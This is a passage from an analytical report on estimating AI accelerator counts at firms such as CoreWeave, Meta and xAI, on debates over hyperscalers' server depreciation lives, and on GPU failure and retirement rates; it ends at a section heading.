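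Cash purchases also give a plausible count, but only because two errors of similar size happened to cancel. Cash purchases leave out $11.2 billion of property that CoreWeave received in 2025 but had not paid for in cash by the end of the year, some of it financed by equipment manufacturers. They also include spending on data center fittings and on equipment not yet in service. These errors might not cancel in another year, as the result for 2023 shows.

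Epoch AI also checks its count of CoreWeave's GPUs against the company's revenue. It assumes that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, that customers use 80% of the available hours, and that new GPUs enter service evenly during each quarter. Under these assumptions, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.13 billion, 4% more.

The same arithmetic is less accurate in the years when the number of GPUs is known. If CoreWeave's fleet grew evenly from 53,000 to 250,000 GPUs during 2024, it averaged about 151,500. At $2 per GPU-hour and 80% use, they would have earned $2.1 billion, 11% more than the actual $1.9 billion. For 2023, the calculation gives $490 million, against actual revenue of $229 million. Cheaper cards and late deliveries could explain much of the 2023 gap, but an analyst working only from revenue would not know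 about either.

The 80% is also a rough assumption. CoreWeave reports that 98% of its 2025 revenue came from customer commitments, and these contracts generally require payment even if the customer doesn't use the capacity. Raising the 80% to 90% would increase the implied revenue to $5.5 billion, 8% above the actual total. The revenue check can therefore detect a 50% error in the count, but not a 10% error.

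Epoch AI's other check uses Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center where Oracle provides computing for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that it had 590 megawatts of computing capacity and 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would provide 734,000 H100e, 6% less than the main estimate. But Abilene's chip count is also an Epoch AI estimate, so this check doesn't test the main estimate against a known count. Abilene is full of Blackwells, and its ratio is well below the 1,210 or so H100e that a megawatt of GB200s should provide. This may be because some of the site's power capacity didn't have racks installed yet.

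None of these checks covers GPUs that CoreWeave had received but not installed. Epoch AI estimates a total stock of about 520,000 GPUs, which leaves 23,000 waiting for power. Elsewhere it says 79,000 were waiting, which would raise the total to 576,000. That larger number looks more like what the company needed for the whole next quarter. CoreWeave's accounts are consistent with either number waiting, because its $9.4 billion of construction in progress would pay for about 200,000 GPUs if it contained nothing else.

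### The depreciation method

The method used earlier for Meta can be tested on CoreWeave. It multiplies the increase in quarterly depreciation by the equipment's useful life in quarters. CoreWeave reported depreciation and amortization of $443 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $1,147 million a year later. It depreciates technology equipment over six years, or 24 quarters, so the increase of $704 million implies $16.9 billion of new equipment in service.

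The cost of CoreWeave's property in service grew by $14.9 billion during 2025. The estimate is 14% higher, the same gap as for Meta. The gap is partly due to the depreciation figures running into early 2026. An error of this size would be acceptable in a rough count, but it matters when an analyst uses depreciation to choose between two similar estimates.

### Meta's 340,000 GPUs

In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year and finish the year with computing power equal to 600,000 Hoppers. Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000, about a third fewer than planned.

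Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it had met the goal, so the plan can't be treated as a count of the chips it had. Meta could have changed its mix of Hoppers and Blackwells as Blackwell deliveries were delayed, and it could have reached 600,000 Hopper-equivalents with other hardware.

Omdia's estimate may cover only part of the year, and its count for Microsoft is 35% below the one calculated earlier from Nvidia's revenue. If Omdia undercounted Meta by the same proportion, Meta would have bought about 344,000 chips, close to the number it had planned.

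The revenue method also supports the plan. If Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue, as Epoch AI estimates, it would have bought about 390,000 Nvidia GPUs in the year to January 2025, including some 350,000 Hoppers. But Epoch AI based that share partly on Omdia's figures for how purchases were split between buyers, so this result is not independent of the one from scaling up Omdia's count.

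Meta's 2024 capital spending of $39.2 billion is consistent with buying either 224,000 or 340,000 GPUs. At $40,000 each, 224,000 would have cost $9.0 billion, or 23% of that spending, and 340,000 would have cost $13.6 billion, or 35%. The higher figure is more likely given Nvidia's sales that year, but only a count of GPUs received, from Meta or its suppliers, could confirm it.

### Counts from sites and from companies

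For xAI, Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity running at the two Colossus sites near Memphis and combines this with xAI's statements about which chips each site contains. This method doesn't use prices or market shares. It gave about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's ownership data.

A site count can miss chips in storage or at sites the analyst doesn't track. xAI reportedly had a smaller data center in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs, which would add about 2% if they were H100s. Timing is a larger problem because capacity comes online in large blocks, usually after the chips have arrived. Epoch AI therefore warns that the method tends to lag behind what xAI owns. It made one exception, counting some B200s that reached Colossus II shortly before they began operating. Epoch AI's later data on chip users put xAI at about 620,000 H100e for the same month, 13% more than the ownership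 figure, so even direct observation of two well-known sites leaves an uncertainty of roughly that size.

In a 2025 investor presentation, Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of AI training capacity at the end of September. It did not explain how it converts chips to H100e. If it used the same peak speeds as Epoch AI, the fleet could be 120,000 H100s, 48,000 Blackwells or a mixture. The number of chips could differ if it used measured training speeds instead. The figure also excludes any data center chips Tesla uses to run finished models, though its cars do most of that work on their own hardware.

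Chip counts at individual sites are most useful as a minimum for a company's total. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100e, by September 2025. It also estimates that Oracle accounts for 7–8% of Nvidia's sales, which implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of that year and that about half went to Abilene. A 3% share would imply about 200,000 H100e, fewer than Epoch AI counts at Abilene alone. The Abilene count therefore rules out a very low share for Oracle, but it can't show whether the share is 7% or 9%.

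### How the errors combine

Most of these estimates multiply and divide several uncertain numbers. If the errors are independent and fairly small, the relative error of the result is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors:

r ≈ √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)

The rule follows from taking logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. A small relative error approximately equals the change in the logarithm, and the variances of independent changes add.

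Suppose a company reports capex of $50 billion, and an analyst wants to estimate how many accelerators bought with that money are in service. The capex is known, but four other factors are uncertain. Each error below is a 90% range relative to the central value.

| Factor | Central value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capex spent on servers | 60% | ±10% |
| Share of that on accelerator systems | 70% | ±15% |
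| Price per installed accelerator | $45,000 | ±10% |
| Share of the accelerators in service | 80% | ±20% |

The central estimate is:

$50 billion × 0.60 × 0.70 ÷ $45,000 × 0.80 ≈ 373,000

The combined error is:

√(0.10² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.20²) = √0.0825 ≈ 29%

The range is therefore about 270,000 to 480,000. If all four factors were wrong in the same direction, the count could be from about 210,000 to 630,000, but this would be rare if the errors are independent.

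The share in service is the largest source of error. Learning it exactly would cut the combined error from 29% to 21%, while learning the exact price would cut it only to 27%. An analyst of this company should therefore look for evidence of what is running before refining the price.

Errors are often related, however. In an AI boom, someone who relies on old accounts may underestimate both the share of capex spent on servers and the share of servers with accelerators. If those two errors always move together, they add directly to make 25%, which raises the combined error to 34%. Other errors offset each other, such as those from using an outdated price and an outdated server share when server prices rise.

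Related errors also affect comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of its simulations and warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is clear which company ranks higher. For example, if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's prices, it has undercounted both Microsoft's and Meta's GPUs, but Microsoft still has more. The ratio of their GPU counts depends mainly on their shares of Nvidia's sales.

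### Which claims a range can contradict

In the worked example, a claim that the company had one million working accelerators from that year's spending would be very hard to believe, because even the extreme case reaches only 630,000. A claim of 600,000 would deserve questions but could be true if several of the estimate's assumptions were wrong. The estimate gives no reason to reject a claim of 450,000.

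CoreWeave's case shows how a second source of evidence narrows the possibilities. Suppose the company had published its equipment cost and power for the end of 2024 but not its GPU count. The table shows what different claims about that count would imply.

| Claimed GPUs | Equipment cost per GPU | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | $61,000 | 2,400 watts |
| 250,000 | $36,600 | 1,440 watts |
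| 280,000 | $32,700 | 1,290 watts |
| 500,000 | $18,300 | 720 watts |

A claim of 500,000 H100s would fail on both power and cost. The chip is rated at 700 watts, which would leave almost no power for the rest of the server, and $18,300 is less than the price of the GPU alone. But 500,000 smaller cards would be possible, since CoreWeave's fleet in 2022 used even less power per GPU, so a claimed GPU count is much easier to test when it names the chip.

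The data could not distinguish a claim of 250,000 GPUs from one of 280,000. CoreWeave's own figures for 2023 work out to 1,320 watts per GPU, close to what the higher claim would require. The claim of 150,000 is harder to reject than that of 500,000, because a company can have power it is not yet using and can pay more than expected for equipment. Accounts and power limits are therefore more useful for setting an upper limit on the number of GPUs than a lower one. Even the upper limit holds only if the chips are in the company's accounts, and an operator whose customers supply their own GPUs could run far more than its property balance implies.

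When an estimate agrees with a company's claimed chip count, it supports the claim less strongly than a disagreement would count against it. In the worked example, a claim of 450,000 chips falls inside the estimated range, but so would a true count of 300,000. The inputs may also depend on the claim being tested, as when Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates partly because of Huang's shipment totals. A wrong method can also produce a plausible number, as the one based on CoreWeave's cash purchases did for 2025. Agreement is stronger evidence when the estimates start from different data, such as CoreWeave's megawatts and its equipment costs, but it still cannot show that every claimed chip exists.

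## Are five- and six-year server lives too long?

To turn a depreciation charge into an amount of equipment, an analyst needs to know the useful life the company has chosen. Critics say the lives that hyperscalers use for servers have become too long. According to Cooper, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have all extended them in recent years, most more than once. Three or four years used to be common, and five or six are now normal. A longer life lowers depreciation in the early years and so raises reported profit. The critics argue that AI chips will not stay useful for that long, which would mean companies are reporting too much profit now and will report too little later.

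### What the companies changed

Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, writes that companies such as Amazon and Alphabet extended server lives from four years to five or six in 2022–2024. Many data centers ran mostly on CPUs at the time, so the companies were probably not making a judgment about GPUs. The table shows one of those extensions and three later changes.

| Company | Effective | Assets | Old life | New life | Effect |
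|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2023 | Servers | 4 years | 6 years | $3.9bn less depreciation in 2023 |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment | 6 years | 5 years | $889m more depreciation in nine months |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets | 4–5 years | 5.5 years | $2.9bn less depreciation in 2025 |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Data center and office buildings | 15 years | 25 years | Minimal benefit to profit in fiscal 2027 |

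Oracle and CoreWeave both use six years for their computing equipment.

Amazon's change covered only a minority of its equipment, which an analyst can work out from the extra depreciation. When a company cuts a six-year life to five, it spreads the remaining book value over one year less:

extra yearly depreciation = cost ÷ (6 × (5 − age at the change))

For new equipment, the extra charge is one-thirtieth of the cost each year. Usvyatsky quotes Amazon's quarterly report, in which the company put the effect at $392 million for the third quarter of 2025, or about $1.6 billion a year. The affected equipment therefore cost about $47 billion if it was all new, or about $28 billion if it was all two years old when its life was shortened. Amazon's servers and networking equipment had cost $172.5 billion by the end of that year, so most of it probably kept its old life. Amazon cited AI as a reason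 for the cut but did not say that the shorter life applies to its accelerators, so the $28–47 billion is not a measure of its AI equipment.

Amazon's charge of about $920 million for early retirements is separate from this effect. It covers the cost Amazon had not yet depreciated, along with related expenses. If Amazon retired the equipment after four years of a six-year life, the original cost was up to $2.8 billion, or between 2% and 3% of the servers and networking equipment Amazon had at the end of 2024. Cooper notes that the charge doesn't prove Amazon's earlier estimates were wrong.

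Microsoft's change in July 2026 did not affect servers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company was extending the lives of "our datacenters and office buildings". "Datacenters" could be read to include the computers inside, but Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 gives lives of five to 15 years for buildings and two to six for servers and network equipment (Microsoft, 2026), so the change from 15 years can only apply to buildings.

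The longer building life does affect Microsoft's capex. American rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Microsoft therefore expects more of its future data center leases to count as operating leases, which its capex figure excludes. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion as a result, while its other investment plans were unchanged. An analyst who missed the accounting change would underestimate Microsoft's purchases by about 140,000 accelerators, assuming the $107,000 of capex per accelerator implied by Meta's 2025 spending.

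Microsoft's range of two to six years does not show which life it uses for GPUs, but its accounts suggest that most of its servers are near the top of the range. Its balance for servers, network equipment and software averaged $174 billion during the year. Depreciating that over four years would produce an annual charge of about $44 billion, more than the $34.3 billion that Microsoft charged for all its property, including buildings. A four-year life would be possible only if much of the equipment was waiting for installation or already fully depreciated.

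### $10 billion of servers over three years and six

The table shows how the assumed server life affects profit if a company makes a single $10 billion purchase of servers at the start of the first year, uses straight-line depreciation and expects no resale value.

| Year | Charge over 3 years | Charge over 6 years | Effect of the longer life on profit | Book value with the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
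| 1 | $3.33bn | $1.67bn | +$1.67bn | $8.33bn |
| 2 | $3.33bn | $1.67bn | +$1.67bn | $6.67bn |
| 3 | $3.33bn | $1.67bn | +$1.67bn | $5.00bn |
| 4 | $0 | $1.67bn | −$1.67bn | $3.33bn |
| 5 | $0 | $1.67bn | −$1.67bn | $1.67bn |
| 6 | $0 | $1.67bn | −$1.67bn | $0 |

Both schedules charge $10 billion in total. After three years, the company with the longer life has reported $5 billion more profit before tax. If its servers keep running, its profit over the next three years is $5 billion lower than the other company's. If it scraps them after three years, it must expense the remaining $5 billion of their cost at once. The cash it paid for the servers is the same in every case.

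A company that buys servers every year may not show this reversal for a long time. Each column below shows how using a six-year life instead of a three-year one changes yearly profit.

| Year | One purchase of $10bn | $10bn every year | $10bn at first, growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$1.7bn | +$1.7bn | +$1.7bn |
| 2 | +$1.7bn | +$3.3bn | +$4.2bn |
| 3 | +$1.7bn | +$5.0bn | +$7.9bn |
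| 4 | −$1.7bn | +$3.3bn | +$10.2bn |
| 5 | −$1.7bn | +$1.7bn | +$13.6bn |
| 6 | −$1.7bn | $0 | +$18.8bn |

If spending is steady, the boost to profit from overlong server lives peaks in the third year and disappears by the sixth. If spending grows 50% a year, the boost is still increasing in the sixth year, because the reduction in depreciation on new servers outweighs the extra depreciation on old ones. Hyperscalers' spending has been growing at about that rate or faster, so overlong lives could raise their profits for years if the old servers stay on the books.

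### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports Burry's estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry calculated that this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. If those percentages are relative to the correct profit, correcting the depreciation would lower Oracle's reported profit by about 21% and Meta's by about 17%.

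Burry argues that companies depreciate Nvidia hardware over five or six years even though Nvidia's rapid product cycle limits its real economic life to two or three. His total is plausible if that premise is right, so the dispute is mainly about how long the chips last. The five hyperscalers' server balances add up to about $670 billion at cost. If half of that is AI equipment, depreciating it over three years instead of six would raise depreciation by about $56 billion a year, or $168 billion over three years. New purchases would raise this figure, and equipment that is already fully depreciated would lower it.

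In September 2025, The Economist estimated that a three-year life would reduce the five hyperscalers' yearly pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year life would double that reduction. It doubles because moving from six years to three raises the yearly charge by one-sixth of the equipment's cost, while moving from six to two raises it by one-third. Burry's average of $59 billion a year is more than twice the $26 billion estimate, partly because it covers later years, when the companies will own more equipment.

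Usvyatsky had raised the problem earlier and more mildly, arguing in July 2024 that six-year lives might be unsustainable as data centers moved from CPUs to GPUs. She returned to the subject in February 2025, after Amazon and Meta had changed their server lives in opposite directions. The accounting writer Francine McKenna, her frequent collaborator, republished Usvyatsky's longer analysis in December 2025, after Burry had made the subject widely known.

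Usvyatsky's criticism differs from Burry's. She thinks companies set their server lives when their fleets were mostly ordinary servers, then failed to revisit them as GPUs took a larger share. On this view, a six-year life may have been reasonable when a company chose it and become too long since. Her explanation fits the dates of the extensions better than an accusation that companies lengthened the lives of GPUs to hide their cost, but it does not explain Meta's extension in 2025, when AI was already driving its spending.

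### Is a long life fraud?

American rules let a company change its estimate of an asset's useful life. Usvyatsky explains that an old estimate that proves too long can be called an error only if it is shown to have been unreasonable given the information available at the time, or if the company is shown to have broken the rules. The auditor must also accept any change, so a company needs evidence to shorten a life as well as to lengthen it.

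The fraud accusation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for it. But an auditor's approval shows only that an estimate was within a reasonable range, and with this much equipment a difference of a year or two is worth billions of dollars. Usvyatsky herself expected companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon and shorten them for GPUs. Through mid-2026, there was little sign of this. Alphabet's accounts for 2025 and Oracle's for the year to May 2026 still used six years for servers, and Microsoft's range went up to six.

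Critics also point out that Amazon and Meta chose different lives for similar hardware. Cooper and Usvyatsky reply that the rules require each company to estimate how long it will itself use the equipment. Usvyatsky says a company that trains models continuously may wear out its GPUs faster than one that mostly runs finished models, and that better cooling can make GPUs last longer. Replacement plans also matter, since one company could intend to sell a server after three years and another to keep the same server for six.

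This reply explains how both companies could be right, but it makes their estimates harder to test, because outsiders cannot see the replacement plans and neither company publishes a separate life for its accelerators. Usvyatsky suggests looking for companies whose server lives fall well outside the industry's range. That can identify an unusual company, but it would miss the problem if every company in the industry were too optimistic.

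### Nvidia's product cycle

Jim Morrow, chief investment officer of Callodine Capital, told Roytburg that the gap between Nvidia's chip releases has shrunk from two years to between 12 and 18 months, so hardware becomes obsolete faster while companies depreciate it more slowly. He compares an old chip to an old laptop that can barely run new software. Morrow has an interest in the argument, since he says he owns no technology shares, and he would benefit if their valuations fell.

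Rihard Jarc, who writes the investment newsletter Uncovered Alpha, puts the true life at only one or two years. He acknowledges that customers still rent H100s three years after Nvidia began selling them, but argues that AI developers are buying so much computing only because investors cover their losses. He adds that the H100 was not old in product generations, because Nvidia adopted its yearly cycle only in late 2024. Since then Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, so the H100 is now two generations behind.

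MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (2025) defends the longer server lives, reversing a criticism MBI Deep Dives had made earlier that year, after readers objected. It argues that a large technology company moves each chip to less demanding work as newer ones arrive. Blackwells take over the training of the largest models, H100s move to running finished models or to smaller training jobs, and A100s do the remaining work. A company with many kinds of work can do this more easily than one that sells a single AI service. This makes five- and six-year lives more plausible for hyperscalers, but they would not suit every owner of the same chips.

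Whether a company removes its old chips when better ones go on sale depends on what is in short supply. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that demand for its cloud still exceeded capacity. If a company can't get enough chips, it has a strong reason to keep the old ones running. If it has enough chips but not enough electricity, replacing them becomes attractive, because a megawatt of GB200s does about 75% more computing than a megawatt of H100s. The yearly product cycle therefore supports a short server life only when electricity is the constraint, and Burry does not show that this is usually the case.

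Nvidia rejected Burry's criticism in a memo to Wall Street analysts. *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (National Law Review, 2025) cites a CNBC report that Nvidia defended lives of four to six years as consistent with how long its customers use GPUs. Nvidia has evidence that outsiders lack, but it also sells more chips if buyers expect them to last. No customer had used an H100 for four years when Nvidia wrote the memo, so the longest experience came from the A100 and older chips. Those chips aged while Nvidia was releasing new generations more slowly, which is the difference that Burry and Morrow consider important.

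Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a similar range of five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear in his 2026 letter to shareholders. This is weak independent evidence because it mostly repeats Amazon's accounting policy.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has acknowledged the risk of owning too much of one generation of chips. In a November 2025 interview, he defended Microsoft's earlier pause in data center expansion as a way to avoid becoming a low-margin host for a single company and getting stuck with old hardware, according to eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*. His concern fits the critics' view that chips lose value quickly, but a manager who expects to keep each chip for six years would also want to spread purchases over several generations.

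### What resale is worth

A company that replaces its servers early can often sell them, and its depreciation should account for their expected resale value. Cooper argues that this reduces the difference in annual depreciation between a short life and a long one. In the $10 billion example, a company that plans to sell after three years for $4 billion charges ($10 billion − $4 billion) ÷ 3, or $2 billion a year. This is $0.33 billion more than the annual charge over six years. Without any resale value, it would be $1.67 billion more.

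The two charges are equal when:

resale value ÷ cost = 1 − (shorter life ÷ longer life)

A company that can sell its servers for half their cost after three years would report the same yearly depreciation as one that keeps them for six years and then throws them away.

Actual prices seem to be somewhat below that level. National Law Review cites a Wall Street Journal report that H100 systems can sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Epoch AI's central price for new H100s also fell by about 17% between 2023 and 2025, so half the price of a new chip in 2025 was about 42% of the original cost. If whole servers held their value equally well, $10 billion of them would sell for at most $4.2 billion after three years. A company using a six-year life would then lose at least $0.8 billion on the sale, much less than the $5 billion it would lose by scrapping them. But prices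 would fall if several hyperscalers tried to sell millions of chips at once.

Companies also choose to use the straight-line method, since American rules allow them to charge more in the early years if the equipment loses its usefulness faster then. One common method for a six-year life charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21. That method would leave $2.9 billion of the $10 billion after three years, compared with $5 billion under the straight-line method. The resale price of up to $4.2 billion could be closer to either figure. Critics could therefore be right that hyperscalers charge too little in the early years, even if the chips run for six years.

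### Will overlong lives show up later?

Cooper argues that a company that sets server lives too long must eventually either shorten them, which raises later depreciation, or record a loss when it retires equipment early. Managers have to explain either one to investors, so they have a reason to choose realistic lives. Amazon shortened server lives and recorded a loss on early retirements in the same period.

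This holds for individual servers, but the growth table shows that a company's total profit can keep benefiting as long as new purchases exceed old ones. Losses from early retirements are easier to spot, though Cooper notes that companies may exclude them from the adjusted profit figures they report alongside the official ones. Managers' incentives also depend on how long they plan to stay, since a manager who expects to leave within three years has less reason to worry about profit in the fourth year.

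A large rise in depreciation, such as the "tsunami" Morrow has warned of, would not show that the server lives were too long. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together had about $241 billion of assets not yet in service on their latest balance sheet dates. If half of that is servers with six-year lives, putting them into service would add about $20 billion a year to depreciation. This increase would come from new equipment and would happen even if every company had estimated its server lives correctly.

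Morrow also told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs without power loses $1 billion to depreciation every month. That is roughly right as a measure of lost value if the chips last three years, but in the accounts, depreciation begins only when the equipment is ready for use. An owner of idle GPUs may therefore report too little expense even if its estimate of their useful life is correct.

### A bad investment with the right useful life

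Rajgopal treats the choice of useful life and the return on the investment as separate questions, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, a company depreciates $10 billion of servers over six years and runs them for all six. They earn $2.5 billion a year after running costs for three years, then $0.5 billion a year for the next three. The company gets back only $9 billion, although its estimate of the servers' life was correct. In the second case, the company also assumes a six-year life, but the servers earn $5 billion a year for three years and are then scrapped. The company makes a $5 billion profit even though its estimate was twice the actual life.

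The first company may also have to record a loss three years before the servers stop running. After three years of use, their book value is $5 billion, but the company expects them to bring in only another $1.5 billion. If it tests these servers for impairment separately from its other assets, American rules require it to write them down to fair value, a loss of at least $3.5 billion.

The investment firm Research Affiliates uses returns of this kind to argue for short lives. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) reports that the firm's chief executive, Chris Brightman, estimates the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. Brightman considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its yearly depreciation, running costs and cost of capital. By his figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more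 than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%.

A chip that makes a loss after depreciation can still be worth running, because the owner has already paid for it and cannot recover that money by switching it off. Dividing Brightman's profits by his returns implies an investment of about $26,000 in the second year and $13,000 in the fourth, a fall of roughly $6,700 a year. If that fall is the depreciation in his calculation, the chip earned about $2,300 more than its other costs in the fourth year. It would be a poor purchase at that point, but the owner should keep running it unless there was a better use for its power and space.

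Brightman argues more broadly that competition forces hyperscalers to replace hardware so quickly that only about a third of their spending adds capacity. That would be bad for investors even if every company shortened the useful lives in its accounts. It would also affect estimates of chip capacity, because a chip that replaces another adds less to a fleet than one installed without removing anything. But evidence for this argument would have to come from the chips that companies actually remove.

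### Counting chips without assuming they retire on schedule

A useful life is a company's forecast of how long it will use its equipment, not a record of when it stops using it. On January 1, 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some equipment from six years to five. An analyst who removed every server at the end of its accounting life would have dropped the five-year-old servers in that group from the count that day, even if they were still working. Meta lengthened its server lives that month, which would have kept some old servers in the count for longer.

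Analysts who use depreciation to estimate new equipment can make a similar mistake. Amazon's shorter useful life added $392 million to depreciation in the third quarter of 2025. Multiplying that by the new life of 20 quarters would overstate new equipment by $7.8 billion. Meta's longer useful life reduced depreciation by about $730 million a quarter on average, so the same calculation over 22 quarters would understate new equipment by $16 billion. If 70% of that went to accelerator systems at $50,000 per accelerator, the accelerator count would be about 225,000 too low.

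Assuming that servers last three years instead of six has a limited effect on the estimated size of a fleet that is growing quickly. In the earlier reconstruction of Meta's servers, equipment from 2021 and 2022 made up about 22% of the total cost at the end of 2025, so assuming that Meta had retired all of it would reduce the estimate by about a fifth. The effect on computing power would be smaller, since older chips are slower and AI took a smaller share of spending in those years. Once growth slows, old chips will make up more of the fleet and the assumption will matter more.

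Meta's accounts also suggest that, after three years, it still had most of the server equipment it bought in 2022. Retirements removed about $4.3 billion of accumulated depreciation in 2025. If the retired equipment was servers three years into a five-year life, Meta had depreciated 60% of its cost, so it originally cost about $7.2 billion. But Meta's server balance grew by $8.7 billion in 2022, so it must have bought at least that much equipment that year and cannot have retired all of it. Much of that equipment was ordinary servers, so this is weaker evidence of how long Meta will keep the accelerators it has bought since.

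## Do older accelerators still count as usable capacity?

An old accelerator adds to a company's capacity only if it still works and its owner still has a reason to run it. We cannot establish either from the useful life in the accounts. Better evidence comes from supercomputer repair logs, the dates when cloud companies withdrew old chips, and the current rental prices of those chips. The effect of old chips on a capacity estimate depends on how fast the fleet is growing.

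### How often chips break

The failure figure that people quote most often comes from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, recounts that the job ran on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages, and GPU memory caused another 72. At a yearly rate, that is:

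(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

Meta was counting interruptions, not replacements, so some readers were mistaken in taking this to mean that 9% of H100s fail each year. In a training job of this kind the GPUs work in step, so an error on one can stop all the others. The faulty GPU can often go back to work after a restart. An H100 also has spare rows of memory that it can use to replace rows that have gone bad.

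Actual replacements are much rarer. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The last row of the table converts the paper's counts to a yearly rate.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
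| Replacements per 100 GPUs per year | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Delta's A100s had about 3,700 critical errors for every GPU the center replaced. The four replaced A100s would no longer start, and the two replaced H100s had memory errors that the spare rows could not fix.

These rates are uncertain because they rest on few replacements. Only two H100s were replaced in 146 days, so the true rate for H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's GPUs were busy only 41–51% of the time on average, and a company that trains models around the clock would work its chips harder. But even at 3% a year, 83% of the chips would still be working after six years.

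Summit, a much larger machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined Summit's logs from January 2020 to May 2022 for double-bit errors, which are memory errors that the chip can detect but not correct. Only 112 of the GPUs, or 0.4%, had any. Thirty-three had more than one, and the laboratory took 11 of those out of service.

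The 0.4% is not a replacement rate either, because a GPU can fail in other ways and most of the 112 stayed in use. The Summit data cover less than two and a half years, not the five and a half that Zeoli describes. Over that period, the monthly number of double-bit errors stayed roughly level, so the memory did not visibly get worse as the chips aged. However, GPUs that had been used more heavily over their lifetime were more prone to these errors.

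The 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge, lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a study of those GPUs as the basis for its assumption that computing hardware depreciates by 0.3 a year. At that constant rate, only about 17% of a fleet would survive for six years, compared with 98% at the rate for Delta's A100s.

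Titan began operating in 2012, and the GPUs that replaced failed ones in 2017 lasted significantly longer, so the problem may have been with the original units rather than GPUs in general. Delta's record is a better guide to the A100s and H100s in today's fleets, although it does not show how they hold up after six or seven years.

Errors also reduce capacity while a GPU is waiting for repair. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU servers were available 99.3–99.4% of the time, losing about ten minutes a day. This hardly matters for a small job, but they estimate that an operator would need about 5% more GPUs than a large job uses to keep it running 99.9% of the time. A count of installed chips therefore slightly overstates what is available for training the largest models, whatever the age of the chips.

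### When cloud companies withdrew old chips

Cloud companies announce when customers can no longer rent a type of chip. Microsoft announced the end of the K80 and the P100 on its Azure cloud and gave customers until September 6, 2023, to move off both (*Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*; *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*). Microsoft's *Atualizações do Azure* gives September 30, 2025, as the end date for machines that used the V100. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, according to Zeoli.

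| Chip | Cloud | Withdrawn | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | Azure | September 2023 | About 7 years after Azure first offered it |
| P100 | Azure | September 2023 | About 7 years after the chip's launch |
| P100 | Google Cloud | September 2026 | About 10 years after the chip's launch |
| V100 | Azure | September 2025 | About 8 years after the chip's launch |

Published ages for a chip can differ because some sources count from its launch and others from the date a cloud company first offered it. Zeoli gives an age of nine years for Google's P100s, although the chip came out in 2016.

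Google kept the P100 about three years longer than Microsoft did, so the age at withdrawal depends on the operator as well as the chip. Microsoft says it periodically retires old hardware to keep its service reliable and high in quality, and that performance has typically more than doubled with each GPU generation. Zeoli stresses that hardware failure was not the reason either company withdrew these chips.

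A withdrawal date shows when the last machines left public rental. The company may have removed most of them earlier, or moved some to internal work afterward. These dates are therefore closer to a maximum than an average, but they do rule out the idea that data center GPUs generally wear out within three years.

Software support can end at about the same age. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13.0 of CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, in August 2025, eight years after the chip's launch. Owners can keep using older versions, but programs written for the new version will not run on a V100. This makes an old chip less useful for new models even if the hardware still works perfectly.

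Google's own chips have lasted about as long. In October 2025, Alphabet's head of infrastructure said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization, according to Zeoli. This is good evidence that chips that old can still be useful, but it doesn't show how many of the original units are left.

### What old chips earn

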